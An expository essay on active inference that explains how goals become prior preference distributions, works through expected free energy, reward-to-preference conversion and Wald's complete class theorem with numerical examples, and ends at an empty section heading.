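# Goals as prior preferences: how active inference recasts desire as prediction

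## What active inference is and how it states a goal

Active inference is a theory of mind and behaviour. It holds that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what an agent's model of the world predicts and what the agent observes. For example, someone who expects a cup on the table but sees none can reduce the mismatch by dropping the expectation or by fetching a cup. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed the theory with many co-authors since the late 2000s. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2019) list applications ranging from eye movements and reading to addiction and trust games.

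Most theories of decision represent a goal by assigning a number to each outcome. Economists call this number utility. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, it is called reward, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as it can. An active inference agent instead has a probability distribution, called its preference distribution or prior preferences, that gives more probability to the outcomes the agent is set to bring about. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of blood temperature. A mammal's model gives high probability to readings near 37°C and hardly any to 33°C. Cold blood is therefore improbable under the model, whereas another theory would give it low utility or reward, and the mammal shivers or finds shelter to bring the readings back to probable values. The main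 dispute about the theory's treatment of goals is whether this account removes wanting itself or only the word "want".

### The generative model

An animal has no direct access to its own core temperature. It has signals from nerve endings, which are its observations, and it must infer the condition behind them, which is a hidden state. The generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states change and how they produce observations. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write its simplest form as a joint probability of observations o and hidden states s:

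P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s)

The first factor is the probability of an observation given a hidden state, and the second is the probability the agent assigns to that state before the observation.

An agent that plans also needs time and action in its model. Most simulations therefore use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard format in engineering. Time moves in steps, each observation depends only on the current hidden state, and each hidden state depends only on the previous one and on what the agent does. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, a philosophical study of these models, describe three tables that fill in the format:

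- A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another under each action.
- C gives the preferred outcomes, as a probability distribution over observations.

Another table, D, holds the agent's beliefs about its starting state. The lettering varies slightly between papers. *Active Inference* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) uses the same A and B but writes the logarithm of the preferences as U.

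Suppose an animal is out on a cold night, and its body is either warm (near 37°C) or chilled. Its temperature sense gives either a normal or a cold reading. In table A, using invented numbers throughout, the reading is correct nine times in ten. In table B, going into a shelter leaves the animal warm with probability 1, and staying in the open leaves it warm with probability 0.25. Table C assigns 0.95 to a normal reading and 0.05 to a cold one. Only table C refers to what the animal is set to bring about, since A and B describe how its senses and surroundings work and could be filled in by an observer who didn't care about the outcome.

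### Surprise and free energy

Surprise, in this literature, is a measure of how improbable an observation is under the agent's model:

surprise = −ln P(o)

An observation with probability 0.95 has a surprise of about 0.05, and one with probability 0.05 has a surprise of about 3. The term does not refer to the feeling of being startled.

To work out P(o) exactly, an agent would have to add up every combination of hidden states that could have led to the observation. In any realistic model there are far too many. Active inference borrows a shortcut from statistics, and the shortcut depends on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

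D[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

The sum runs over all possibilities x. It is zero only when Q and P are equal, and it grows fast when Q puts weight on something P makes nearly impossible. Swapping Q and P generally changes the result.

Now let Q(s) be the agent's current belief about the hidden state, and P(s | o) the belief that an exact application of Bayes' rule would produce. Free energy is the divergence between them plus the surprise:

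F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

Because a KL divergence cannot be negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise. Using an equivalent form of the expression, the agent can calculate free energy from Q and the generative model alone, without the intractable sum. The name comes from physics, but the quantity is statistical and has no direct link to heat or work.

Perception means adjusting Q to make the divergence as small as the agent can. This doesn't change the second term, because the agent has already made its observations. According to Tschantz and colleagues, perception yields an estimate of surprise, but only action can reduce the surprise itself, by changing the observations. The best-known objection is that such an agent should sit in a dark room where nothing happens. The reply is that hunger and thirst would soon surprise any creature whose model predicts a fed body.

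### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Free energy applies to observations the agent already has. To choose between plans, the agent must score observations that have not arrived. For each plan it uses B to predict the hidden states that would follow and A to predict the observations those states would produce. The result is the plan's predictive distribution, Q(o | π), where π stands for the plan. The score is the plan's expected free energy, G, and lower is better. Friston and colleagues give it in two forms. The first is

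G = D[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

The KL divergence is the risk, which measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts are from those it prefers. The other term is the ambiguity, where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and E is an average over the hidden states the plan leads to. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. A noisy discotheque is highly ambiguous because knowing who is in the room does not determine what one will hear.

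The second form rearranges the same quantity:

G = −E[ln C(o)] − information gain

The first part is low when the plan leads to outcomes that C makes probable. Information gain is how much the agent expects the plan's observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. It is subtracted, so a larger gain counts in the plan's favor.

For the animal on the cold night, the two plans come out as follows (the figures are rounded, which accounts for an odd hundredth):

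| | Stay in the open | Enter the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a normal reading | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Risk | 1.50 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguity | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Negative expected log preference | 2.11 | 0.35 |
| Information gain | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Expected free energy, by either form | 1.83 | 0.35 |

Staying out would give the animal information, because it does not know whether it would end up chilled and a temperature reading would help it find out. In the shelter it is certain of being warm, so it has nothing to learn. But the preference for normal readings outweighs the information, so the shelter scores better. The agent then turns scores into choices by giving each plan a probability proportional to exp(−γG), where γ expresses its confidence in the scoring. With γ at 1, the animal enters the shelter about 81 per cent of the time.

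Suppose we change only C, so that normal and cold readings each get one half. The expected free energy of staying out falls to 0.41 and that of the shelter rises to 0.69, so the animal now tends to stay in the cold. It prefers neither reading, so its choice depends only on how much it expects to learn. Sajid and colleagues found the same effect in simulation when they removed the reward from FrozenLake, a small grid-world game used to test learning programs. Their active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model. So did a reinforcement learner that tracked its own uncertainty, but a simpler reinforcement learner did not. When an agent has nothing left to learn, information gain is the same for every plan, and preferences alone determine the choice.

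These formulas use C for the preference distribution to distinguish it from the probability of an observation according to the rest of the model. Papers often write the two alike. Friston and colleagues write the preference distribution as P(o), which could also mean the predicted probability. The two probabilities can differ widely. If the animal stays out, tables A and B give a normal reading a probability of 0.30, while C gives it 0.95. Using the same notation for both makes a goal look like another forecast, and readers who miss the double meaning will find it hard to see how an agent could expect one thing and prefer another.

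Parr and Friston argue by reduction to absurdity that an agent should rank plans by this score. If a creature that minimises free energy had no prior belief that it would choose plans with low expected free energy, it would infer, and so carry out, plans that fail to minimise free energy. This contradicts the description of the creature. The argument assumes that the creature minimises free energy, and is only as good as that assumption. It also doesn't specify C, so a creature could satisfy it while preferring 37°C, 20°C or nothing in particular. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) try to justify the theory from physical assumptions about how biological agents interact with their surroundings. They conclude that any behaviour meeting those assumptions minimises risk and ambiguity.

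### From 2009 to 2015

The formal treatment of plans and preferences came fairly late to active inference. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) did not use it in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*. They wanted to show that an agent could learn purposeful behaviour without any notion of reward, value or utility, and they tested this on the mountain car, a standard control problem. A car must park on a hill too steep for its engine, so it has to move away from its goal first, reversing up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

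They first added artificial forces to the landscape, tuned so that a car left to itself would back up, roll forward and come to rest at the parking place at the top of the hill. The agent spent 16 trials there with its capacity for action switched off. Random pushes knocked the car about, the added forces carried it back to the goal, and the agent in effect learned to expect that it would end up there. The experimenters then removed the forces, switched action on and switched learning off. The real landscape no longer matched the agent's predictions, so the agent acted to cancel the difference. It reversed, gathered speed, climbed the hill and stayed at the top, even when a simulated wind pushed against it.

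The strength of the agent's expectations played the role that motivation plays in other theories. When the experimenters lowered the precision of those expectations, meaning the agent's confidence in them, the car first rocked back and forth more cautiously than necessary, then wavered at the bottom of the valley, and finally stopped resisting gravity. Switching off learning also mattered, because an agent that kept learning from the real hill might have come to expect its actual dynamics, and would then have had no reason to climb it.

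Friston and colleagues concede that one could accuse them of having done all the hard work when they built the training world. They answer that the agent never needed a goal, since "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent." This is a fair description of the car, and it shows how little the experiment establishes about desire in general. The experimenters' code specified the desired state from the start, as a bell-shaped distribution centred on the parking place, and that state reached the agent only through training.

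Three years later, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argued in *What is value* for control without cost functions, a cost being a reward with its sign reversed. They offered two kinds of model. In one, the agent's prior beliefs about how one state follows another copy the transitions that the best plan would produce, and its actions fulfil those beliefs. This reproduces optimal behaviour, but somebody must first solve the control problem to specify the beliefs.

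In the other kind of model, the agent works out its own actions. The model has tables A and B, much as in later work, and a vector c that gives a prior distribution over the final hidden state. Friston and colleagues used it on the mountain car problem again, now with 1,024 combinations of position and velocity, five strengths of push and 16 time steps. They set c to "parked, at rest, in the right place", and the agent inferred a sequence of pushes that would lead to this ending, backing away from the goal first as before. They no longer used the word "cost" to describe the goal, but they say plainly that c specifies it, and c is separate from the tables that describe how the world works.

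Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, next compared whole plans. Their agent believes in advance that it will choose plans which minimise the KL divergence between the states it can reach and the states it believes it should occupy. This divergence is effectively the risk term, though they did not call it that. It splits into expected utility and a bonus for keeping one's options open, but does not account for how much the agent would learn from its observations. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, added this with expected free energy, which they divided into extrinsic value, defined by prior preferences or goals, and epistemic value, which is information gain. Junker and colleagues know of no earlier version of the theory that looks ahead in this way, and most later models with discrete choices derive from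 the 2015 version.

### Two designs and one question

The 2009 car and the 2015 planner pursue goals by different means. The car runs on what the literature calls optimistic priors. An optimistic prior is a prediction of a favourable condition that resists revision, so that the agent acts to make it true. An animal built this way predicts a body at 37°C tonight, whatever the weather. When its nerves report 35°C, it treats the report as an error to remove and shivers. One and the same prediction says what the animal expects and what it pursues, which is why the prediction has to be stubborn: if the animal came to accept 35°C as normal, it would stop shivering. (Critics have made a good deal of this demand for stubbornness.)

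The planner keeps a separate preference distribution, C. An animal built this way can accurately predict that it will be at 35°C if it stays out, and go indoors because that forecast is far from C. Learning does not undermine its goal either. Junker and colleagues observe that the standard models include rules for updating A and B from experience, and that researchers have written far less about rules for updating C.

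Much of the dispute over desire in active inference comes from confusing these designs, which the literature often describes in similar terms. Friston and colleagues, in 2017, use the planner design throughout but still describe behaviour as "fulfilling optimistic predictions". A brain-imaging study, *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, explains that the agent has prior preferences about its goal states and that the theory calls these "beliefs". Some designs are real hybrids. Parr and Friston compare the usual planner, in which preferences affect only the ranking of plans, with a variant that puts preferences directly into the agent's beliefs about the future, so that its expectations shift towards what it prefers. They think this variant fits human psychology, and remark that nobody would shop for ingredients without believing that dinner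 would follow. The example is less decisive than it seems, because a shopper needs to believe only that dinner will follow if they shop, and a planner whose forecasts are not biased by its preferences can predict that too.

Active inference seems to threaten the traditional Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. The theory holds that beliefs and desires are distinct kinds of mental state, and that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Philosophers often distinguish the two by "direction of fit", meaning that a belief should change to fit the world, whereas the world should change to fit a desire. If a preference is fundamentally a prediction, there may be only one kind of state. Thomas Parr and co-authors take this view in a 2022 textbook, quoted by Junker and colleagues, where they write that the approach "replaces the notion of value with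 the notion of (prior) belief".

Junker and colleagues think the replacement is largely verbal in the planner's case. "Belief" in this literature means any probability distribution over a set of states, and a distribution's direction of fit depends on how the system uses it. The agent revises table B when its observations contradict it. It uses table C to choose actions, and does not revise it after a run of cold nights. On that reasoning, calling C a prior does not show whether the agent has desires. To determine that, one has to look at what changes C and what C affects. The claim that desire has disappeared is strongest for the 2009 design, which uses a single set of expectations for everything. Most of the models that researchers now use to explain planning and choice follow the 2015 design.

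## Turning a reward function into a preference distribution

An agent with a separate preference distribution needs someone to fill in table C. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that such agents generally can't learn what they should pursue, and that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of C affects them. Many of the tasks used to test these agents come from reinforcement learning, so the goal is already defined as a reward. A standard formula converts the reward into a preference distribution. The formula also works in reverse, so some writers treat reward and prior preference as the same thing.

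### The formula and its inverse

Suppose a bird visits a bush and finds no berries, one berry or two, and its reward R is the number of berries. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use this conversion:

C(o) = exp(βR(o)) / Σ exp(βR(o′))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes o′. The exponential makes every value positive and keeps the outcomes in the same order, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature, β, is a positive number that sets how sharply C concentrates on the best outcomes. (The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability of a system's states from their energies. In machine learning it is the softmax function.) For the bird:

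| | No berries | One berry | Two berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| exp(R) | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| C at β = 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| C at β = 3 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each extra berry multiplies the probability by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 3.

The inverse takes the logarithm:

R(o) = ln C(o) / β + constant

At β = 1 the logarithms of the three probabilities are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, which are the original rewards minus 2.41. We can't recover that constant from C, because adding the same number to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which leaves C unchanged. We can't recover the scale of the rewards from C either, since rewards of 0, 3 and 6 with β at 1 produce the same C as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β at 3.

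With β at 1, the preferences of the animal on the cold night (0.95 for a normal reading, 0.05 for a cold one) correspond to a reward 2.94 higher for the normal reading. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) also converts preferences into rewards in practice, building a learning program's reward from the logarithm of a preference distribution plus a bonus for information.

### Why a logarithm

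Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, prove that rewards must be a positive multiple of the logarithm of probability if they meet three requirements. Rewards must be real numbers. The reward for two things together, such as a coffee and a croissant, must equal the reward for the first plus the reward for the second given the first. More probable events must have higher rewards. Intuitively, probabilities multiply where rewards add, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) reaches the same formula for differences in utility.

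The third requirement assumes the link between probability and desirability, so the proof can't be evidence for that link. The requirement also has an odd consequence for events that include more than one outcome. The event "one or two berries" has probability 0.91 and log probability −0.09, which is higher than the −0.41 for exactly two berries. By this measure, the bird should be happier to learn that it will find one or two berries than that it will find exactly two. In ordinary decision theory, the value of "one or two berries" lies between the value of one and the value of two. The logarithm of a preference distribution therefore behaves like a reward for fully described outcomes but not for events that include several of them.

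### Rescaling the rewards

Doubling every reward has the same effect on C as doubling β. This doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected reward, since the expected reward of every plan doubles, but it might change those of an active inference agent, because the information gain stays the same.

The bird can make a single visit to one of two bushes. The familiar bush has one berry or two with equal probability, purely by luck, so the bird has nothing to learn there. The unfamiliar bush is either barren, with no berries, or rich, with two. The bird considers these equally probable and will know which is true after one look.

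| | Familiar bush | Unfamiliar bush |
|---|---|---|
| Expected berries | 1.5 | 1 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy at β = 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Expected free energy at β = 2 | 1.14 | 1.45 |

A bird that maximises expected reward goes to the familiar bush however the rewards are scaled. The active inference bird favours the unfamiliar bush when β is 1, but doubling the rewards makes it favour the familiar one. The switch comes at a β of about 1.39. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that, in general, minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising expected reward plus 1/β times the information gain. So β determines how much reward a given amount of information is worth. The original reward function doesn't specify this, so whoever does the conversion has to choose it.

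Reward maximisers can also value information, provided they can use it later. Suppose the bird makes four visits, and each bush's supply of berries stays the same between them. If the bird tries the unfamiliar bush first and then keeps to the better one, it can expect 6.25 berries, compared with 6 from always visiting the familiar bush. Doubling the rewards raises these totals to 12.5 and 12, so the choice stays the same.

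Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, disputes a comparison in which Noor Sajid and co-authors placed an agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm held a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, the agent could not leave an arm once it had entered, and a cue elsewhere showed which arm held the reward. The comparison presented an expected-utility agent as indifferent to the cue. Kuhn calculates that guessing is worth 0 on average and looking at the cue first is worth 1, so the agent should look. For a reward maximiser, information is worth the extra reward it leads to, so its value grows with the rewards. Active inference adds a separate value for information that does not grow with the rewards.

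### Conditions and hard cases

The formula fails if the sum is infinite. Da Costa and colleagues assume a finite number of states with finite rewards, so their sum is always finite. But if a bush could hold any number of berries, the exponentials would grow without limit and no value of β would give a distribution. An upper limit on the rewards doesn't guarantee a finite sum, because infinitely many outcomes with a reward of zero would each add 1 to it. Ortega and Braun state their conversion theorem for any countable set of outcomes (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) with rewards below some limit. The example with zero rewards meets these conditions, so the theorem also needs to require a finite sum. Whether the sum is finite can depend on β. If outcome number n has a reward of −ln n, the sum is finite at β = 2 and infinite at β = 1.

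For a continuous quantity such as temperature, an integral replaces the sum. A reward that falls with the square of the distance from 37°C becomes a normal distribution centred on 37°C, with a precision of 2β.

The preference distribution also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose we split "one berry" into "one red berry" and "one blue berry", each with a reward of 1. At β = 1, the total probability of finding one berry rises from 0.24 to 0.39, and the probability of finding two falls from 0.67 to 0.53. The bird's rewards haven't changed, and the split wouldn't affect a reward maximiser's choices.

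Finite rewards never produce a probability of zero, but someone who fills in C directly might enter a zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any plan with the slightest chance of that outcome has infinite risk. A bird whose C gives zero to meeting a hawk would rate a bush where the chance is one in a thousand as no safer than a bush where it is one in two. Torresan and colleagues define a "hard" goal as one that puts most of the probability on a single state and leaves every other state close to, but not at, zero. A probability of 0.001 counts as a penalty of 6.9, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ as a penalty of 36.8. A programmer who replaces a zero with a tiny number just to avoid an error is therefore also deciding how much the agent will give up to avoid the outcome.

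The formula also assumes that reward depends only on the outcome. But a long flight may use up the bird's energy, and a berry may be worth less after a large meal, so the bird's reward may also depend on its actions or its history. Da Costa and colleagues handle this by redefining a state as a combination of the previous state, the previous action and the current state. With 100 states and four actions, this gives up to 40,000 combinations. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, generalise this approach by adding to the state whatever the reward depends on. If later rewards count for less, for instance, the state has to include the current discount. Torresan and colleagues describe a simpler option, common in work on large problems, of treating the reward signal as one more observation and giving the agent preferences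 over it.

When rewards add up over time, their preference distributions multiply. If the bird makes two visits, the preference for a pair of outcomes is the preference for the first times the preference for the second. At β = 1, this is 0.44 for finding two berries both times. It is 0.06 both for finding one berry each time and for finding none and then two, because the totals are equal. A product of this kind can't represent a preference for a steady supply over one that swings between plenty and nothing. That would require a reward that depends on history, and the states would have to include that history.

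Long sequences are also a problem because their probabilities tend to be very small. Even the best sequence of ten visits has a probability of only 0.017, and for most infinite sequences the log probability goes to minus infinity. Ortega and Braun therefore switch to the average reward per step.

Losing the constant can also change which plan is best if the bird is free to stop early. With two berries at each visit, three visits are worth 6 in the original rewards and one visit is worth 2. The rewards recovered from C are all negative, so three visits are worth −1.22 and one is worth −0.41, and the bird would do better to stop after one. Adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only when every plan has the same number of steps.

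### How much the equivalence shows

Sajid, Ball and colleagues compare active inference with reinforcement learning and call the contrast between maximising reward and fulfilling preferences "a false distinction" in one sense. One can read a reward function as a log preference, and vice versa. Yet they also hold that matching a distribution differs from maximising reward. A maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while a matcher tries to spend time in each state in proportion to its preferred probability. If the bird could choose any mixture of outcomes, a maximiser would take two berries every time. A matcher with β at 1 would take two berries 67 per cent of the time, one 24 per cent and none 9 per cent, for an average of 1.58 berries.

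Both statements are correct. An identity that Rosas and colleagues set out shows how they fit together. With β at 1,

expected reward = ln Z − cross-entropy

Z is the sum from the conversion formula, and the cross-entropy is the average of −ln C over the outcomes the agent predicts. For the familiar bush, subtracting the cross-entropy from ln Z gives 2.41 − 0.91 = 1.5, the expected number of berries. Since Z is the same for every plan, minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximising expected reward. But risk is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so it favours plans whose outcomes are spread out. Writing the reward as a distribution therefore doesn't by itself change the agent's choices. The agent matches its outcomes to that distribution because its plans are scored by their divergence from it. If the spread is only noise in the observations, the ambiguity term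 cancels the advantage and leaves the information gain. As β grows, expected reward counts for more and spread for less, which is the basis of the optimality results of Da Costa and colleagues.

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) presents active inference as a generalisation of reward. It treats Bayesian reinforcement learning as the special case in which the agent has a precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and only vague preferences about everything else. This is wrong about what the preference distribution C can express. With finitely many outcomes, none with zero probability, every C corresponds to a reward function through the inverse formula, so C can't represent any goal that a reward function can't. Any extra generality must come from the information gain.

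Information gain doesn't fit into a reward for outcomes. Wei shows that one can write the whole of expected free energy as a reward, but only as a reward for having certain beliefs. When an agent considers two situations equally likely, an ordinary expected reward is the average of its values in the two situations. The information gain at the unfamiliar bush is zero if the bird knows the bush is barren and zero if it knows the bush is rich, but 0.69 if the bird is unsure, rather than the average of zero.

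Kuhn uses the distinction economists draw between utility and reward to attack the strong claim. A paraglider chooses between a mountain 1 km high, with a 0.6 chance of reaching the top, and one 1.5 km high, with a 0.4 chance. Failure on either lands the paraglider in a chasm, with zero reward. The expected height is 0.6 km for both mountains and the outcomes are equally uncertain, so an agent whose C comes from the heights is indifferent. In economics, a cautious paraglider's utility could instead be, say, the square root of the height, which gives the lower mountain an expected utility of 0.6 and the higher one 0.49. Kuhn argues that active inference can reproduce this preference only by admitting utility functions that differ between agents, which Kuhn finds hard to reconcile with the theory's physicalist outlook.

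This objection applies to the habit of converting a task's raw rewards, but not to the conversion itself, because one can put the paraglider's utility into the formula in place of the height. Sajid and colleagues already maintain that what counts as rewarding depends on the agent, not its environment. Kuhn adds that the two kinds of agent act alike only if utility equals reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Even then they may still act differently, since multiplying the rewards by 2 sent the bird to a different bush.

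Reward can also enter a probabilistic model without becoming a preference over outcomes. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with a method from reinforcement learning that does this. Control as inference adds an artificial variable that records whether a step was optimal, and sets the probability that it was optimal to exp(r), where r is the reward for the current state and action. Subtracting a constant from the rewards keeps r at or below zero, so that exp(r) is a valid probability. The agent then assumes that its steps will be optimal and infers which actions would make them so. In the version of active inference that Millidge and colleagues consider, preferences bias the agent's model of its own observations. They conclude that control as inference, unlike active inference, keeps an accurate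 model of the world separate from the agent's goals. A planner with its own table C also keeps them separate, so the mixing comes from the agent's design, not from taking the exponential of a reward.

Rewards are easy to restate in other terms. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) recasts expected utility maximisation as making the world describable in fewer bits under a particular code. In a code based on the bird's C at β = 1, two berries take about 0.6 bits and none takes about 3.5. The mathematics is the same as in the identity above. Writing the bird's reward as a log probability is weak evidence that its desire for berries is a prediction, just as writing it as a code length is weak evidence that the bird is trying to compress data. After the conversion, the bird still has one distribution for what it expects and another for what it prefers.

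Rosas and colleagues describe another transformation, named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, that does change the agent's expectations. It raises the probability of the better outcomes and shrinks their rewards to compensate. The original bird gives the unfamiliar bush a 50 per cent chance of two berries. A transformed bird gives it 75 per cent, but values two berries at only 0.67 and one berry at 0.5. This bird scores the familiar bush at 0.6 and the unfamiliar one at 0.5, so it makes the same choice as a reward maximiser with the original numbers. No choice between plans would reveal that the second bird is more optimistic and less keen on berries. Telling the two apart would require other evidence about what each bird expects, such as how it revises its expectations after finding a bush empty.

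## What the complete class theorem proves and what it does not

Active inference researchers often cite the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald published in 1947, to justify replacing rewards with priors. The theorem links good decisions to prior beliefs about the state of the world, but it represents the severity of mistakes separately from those beliefs. It therefore does not guarantee that priors can replace a reward function.

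### Admissible rules

A traveller wants to catch a ferry that leaves today from either the north pier or the south pier. Waiting at the wrong pier costs four hours. The traveller could also stop to ask, which takes an hour, or go round the bay by bus, which takes three hours longer than the ferry. The losses, in hours, are:

| | Ferry leaves from the north | Ferry leaves from the south |
|---|---|---|
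| a: go to the north pier | 0 | 4 |
| b: go to the south pier | 4 | 0 |
| c: stop and ask | 1 | 1 |
| d: take the bus | 3 | 3 |

One decision rule beats another if its loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule beats it. Asking beats the bus, so the bus is inadmissible. The other three options are admissible.

A rule may also involve chance. Suppose there were nobody to ask. Neither pier would beat the bus on its own, since either might mean a loss of four hours. But tossing a coin to choose a pier would mean an average loss of two hours wherever the ferry left from, so the bus would still be inadmissible.

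Let p be the traveller's probability that the ferry leaves from the south. The expected losses are 4p for the north pier, 4(1 − p) for the south pier, 1 for asking and 3 for the bus. Asking is optimal when p is between 1/4 and 3/4. The traveller should go to the north pier if p is below that range and to the south pier if it is above. The bus is never optimal, because asking always loses two fewer hours.

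Wald's theorem extends this pattern to other problems. Its simplest version assumes that there are finitely many states, losses have a lower limit, the agent may randomise, and the set of achievable losses includes its own lower edge (otherwise rules could keep improving without ever reaching a best one). Under these conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior, and any rule that is optimal for no prior is beaten by one that is optimal for some prior. The rules that are optimal for some prior are therefore called a "complete class", because nobody has a reason to look outside it.

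The proof is geometric. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its loss if the ferry leaves from the north and its loss if the ferry leaves from the south. Choosing between two rules at random gives the points on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge of this region, where a straight line can touch the region without crossing into it. The slope of that line gives the prior. The region has a corner at c, where lines of many different slopes can touch it, so asking is optimal for a range of priors.

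Usually an agent observes something before it acts. A rule then lists what to do after each possible observation, and its loss in each state is an average over the observations. (Statisticians call this average "risk", but it is unrelated to the risk term in expected free energy.) Suppose a sign at the crossroads points to the correct pier 80 per cent of the time. Following it loses 0.8 hours on average in either state, and doing the opposite loses 3.2. Following the sign now beats asking, so asking has become inadmissible. Whether a rule is admissible depends on the losses, the evidence and the alternatives. The theorem holds all three fixed and varies only the prior.

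### Infinitely many states

The conclusion is weaker when the number of possible states is infinite. Statisticians from Wald onwards showed that, quite generally, every admissible rule is a limit of rules that are each optimal for some prior (Johnstone, 2019, *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*). Suppose a thermometer has normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, and the penalty for an estimate is its squared error. Reporting the reading itself is admissible. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance v, the best estimate is v/(v + 1) times the reading. This is 0.99 times the reading when v is 99, and it gets closer to the reading as v grows. It never equals the reading, because the prior would have to be spread evenly over an infinite line, and no probability distribution can be.

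Wald's early theory required the set of possible distributions to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), which excludes the thermometer example if the temperature could be any number. Wald weakened this requirement in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949).

Not every limit of this kind is admissible. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that when three or more thermometers measure unrelated temperatures and the penalty is the total squared error, another rule beats the seemingly obvious one of reporting each reading as it stands. A later version of the better rule multiplies every reading by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where k is the number of readings and S is the sum of their squares, so readings of 1, 2 and 2 become 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78. The average total error is lower whatever the true temperatures are. Johnstone recounts that the result shocked statisticians, and that Lawrence Brown then showed it was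 not limited to squared error or normal distributions. If statisticians could overlook a better rule in such a simple problem, we can hardly take for granted that the habits of people and animals are admissible.

Active inference papers often cite a later version of the theorem, from Brown's *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces* (1981). This version covers most estimation problems with finitely many possible observations, even if there are infinitely many states. Brown builds the complete class in steps, and at each step finds the optimal rules for a modified version of the problem. If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, the resulting class contains exactly the admissible rules.

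A coin example shows why the steps are necessary. Someone tosses a coin twice and estimates its chance of heads by the proportion of heads, so the estimate is 0, 1/2 or 1. This rule is admissible under squared error. But to answer exactly 0 after two tails, a Bayesian must be certain at that point that the coin never lands heads. The prior can therefore allow only coins that always land heads or always land tails. Under that prior a mixed result is impossible, so the prior doesn't determine an estimate after one. The estimate of 1/2 has to come from a second prior, which applies only to mixed results. The rule is sensible, but it would be strange to describe the two priors as one person's beliefs about the coin.

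### What active inference researchers take from it

Some papers in this literature state the theorem carefully. In *Observing the Observer (I)* (2010), Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, including Friston, restrict it to admissible rules. They mention a loss function alongside the prior beliefs and say that the solution is not unique. Friston and colleagues give much the same version in their 2012 paper on control without cost functions.

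Other statements of the theorem drop the restriction. Friston (2022), in *Computational psychiatry*, writes that "for any pair of behaviours and reward functions" there are priors under which the behaviour is Bayes optimal. Wei offers nearly the same sentence as "one reading" of the theorem. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (2023), which applies the theory to a form of psychotherapy, drops both the restriction and the reward function. It reads the theorem as suggesting that a suitable prior exists for any behaviour, including pathological behaviour.

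The traveller who takes the bus is a counterexample to Friston's and Wei's wording. The table of losses supplies the reward function, the bus is the behaviour, and no prior about the piers makes it optimal. One can rescue the sentence by restricting it to admissible behaviour, or by letting something other than the prior vary, but the second repair turns it into a different claim. Four claims are easy to confuse here:

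| Claim | What may vary | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Every admissible rule is optimal for some prior, or is a limit of such rules | The prior | Yes, under Wald's conditions |
| One can write a reward as a log probability | The notation | Yes, if the probabilities can add up to 1 |
| Different priors and losses can lead to the same choices | The prior and the losses together | Yes, if their product stays the same |
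| Any behaviour is optimal under some description | Everything | Yes, but trivially |

Rewriting a reward as a log probability takes only the exponential formula, and it works whether or not the behaviour is admissible. It also produces a different kind of distribution from Wald's prior. With β at 1, the traveller's delays of 0, 1, 3 and 4 hours get preferred probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. These describe how the traveller would like the day to go, but the traveller still needs p to guess where the ferry is. Active inference calls both distributions priors, so a theorem about one is easily mistaken for a theorem about the other. Wei's comparison with reward-seeking agents relies on the exponential formula and does not need Wald's theorem.

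### Trading beliefs against costs

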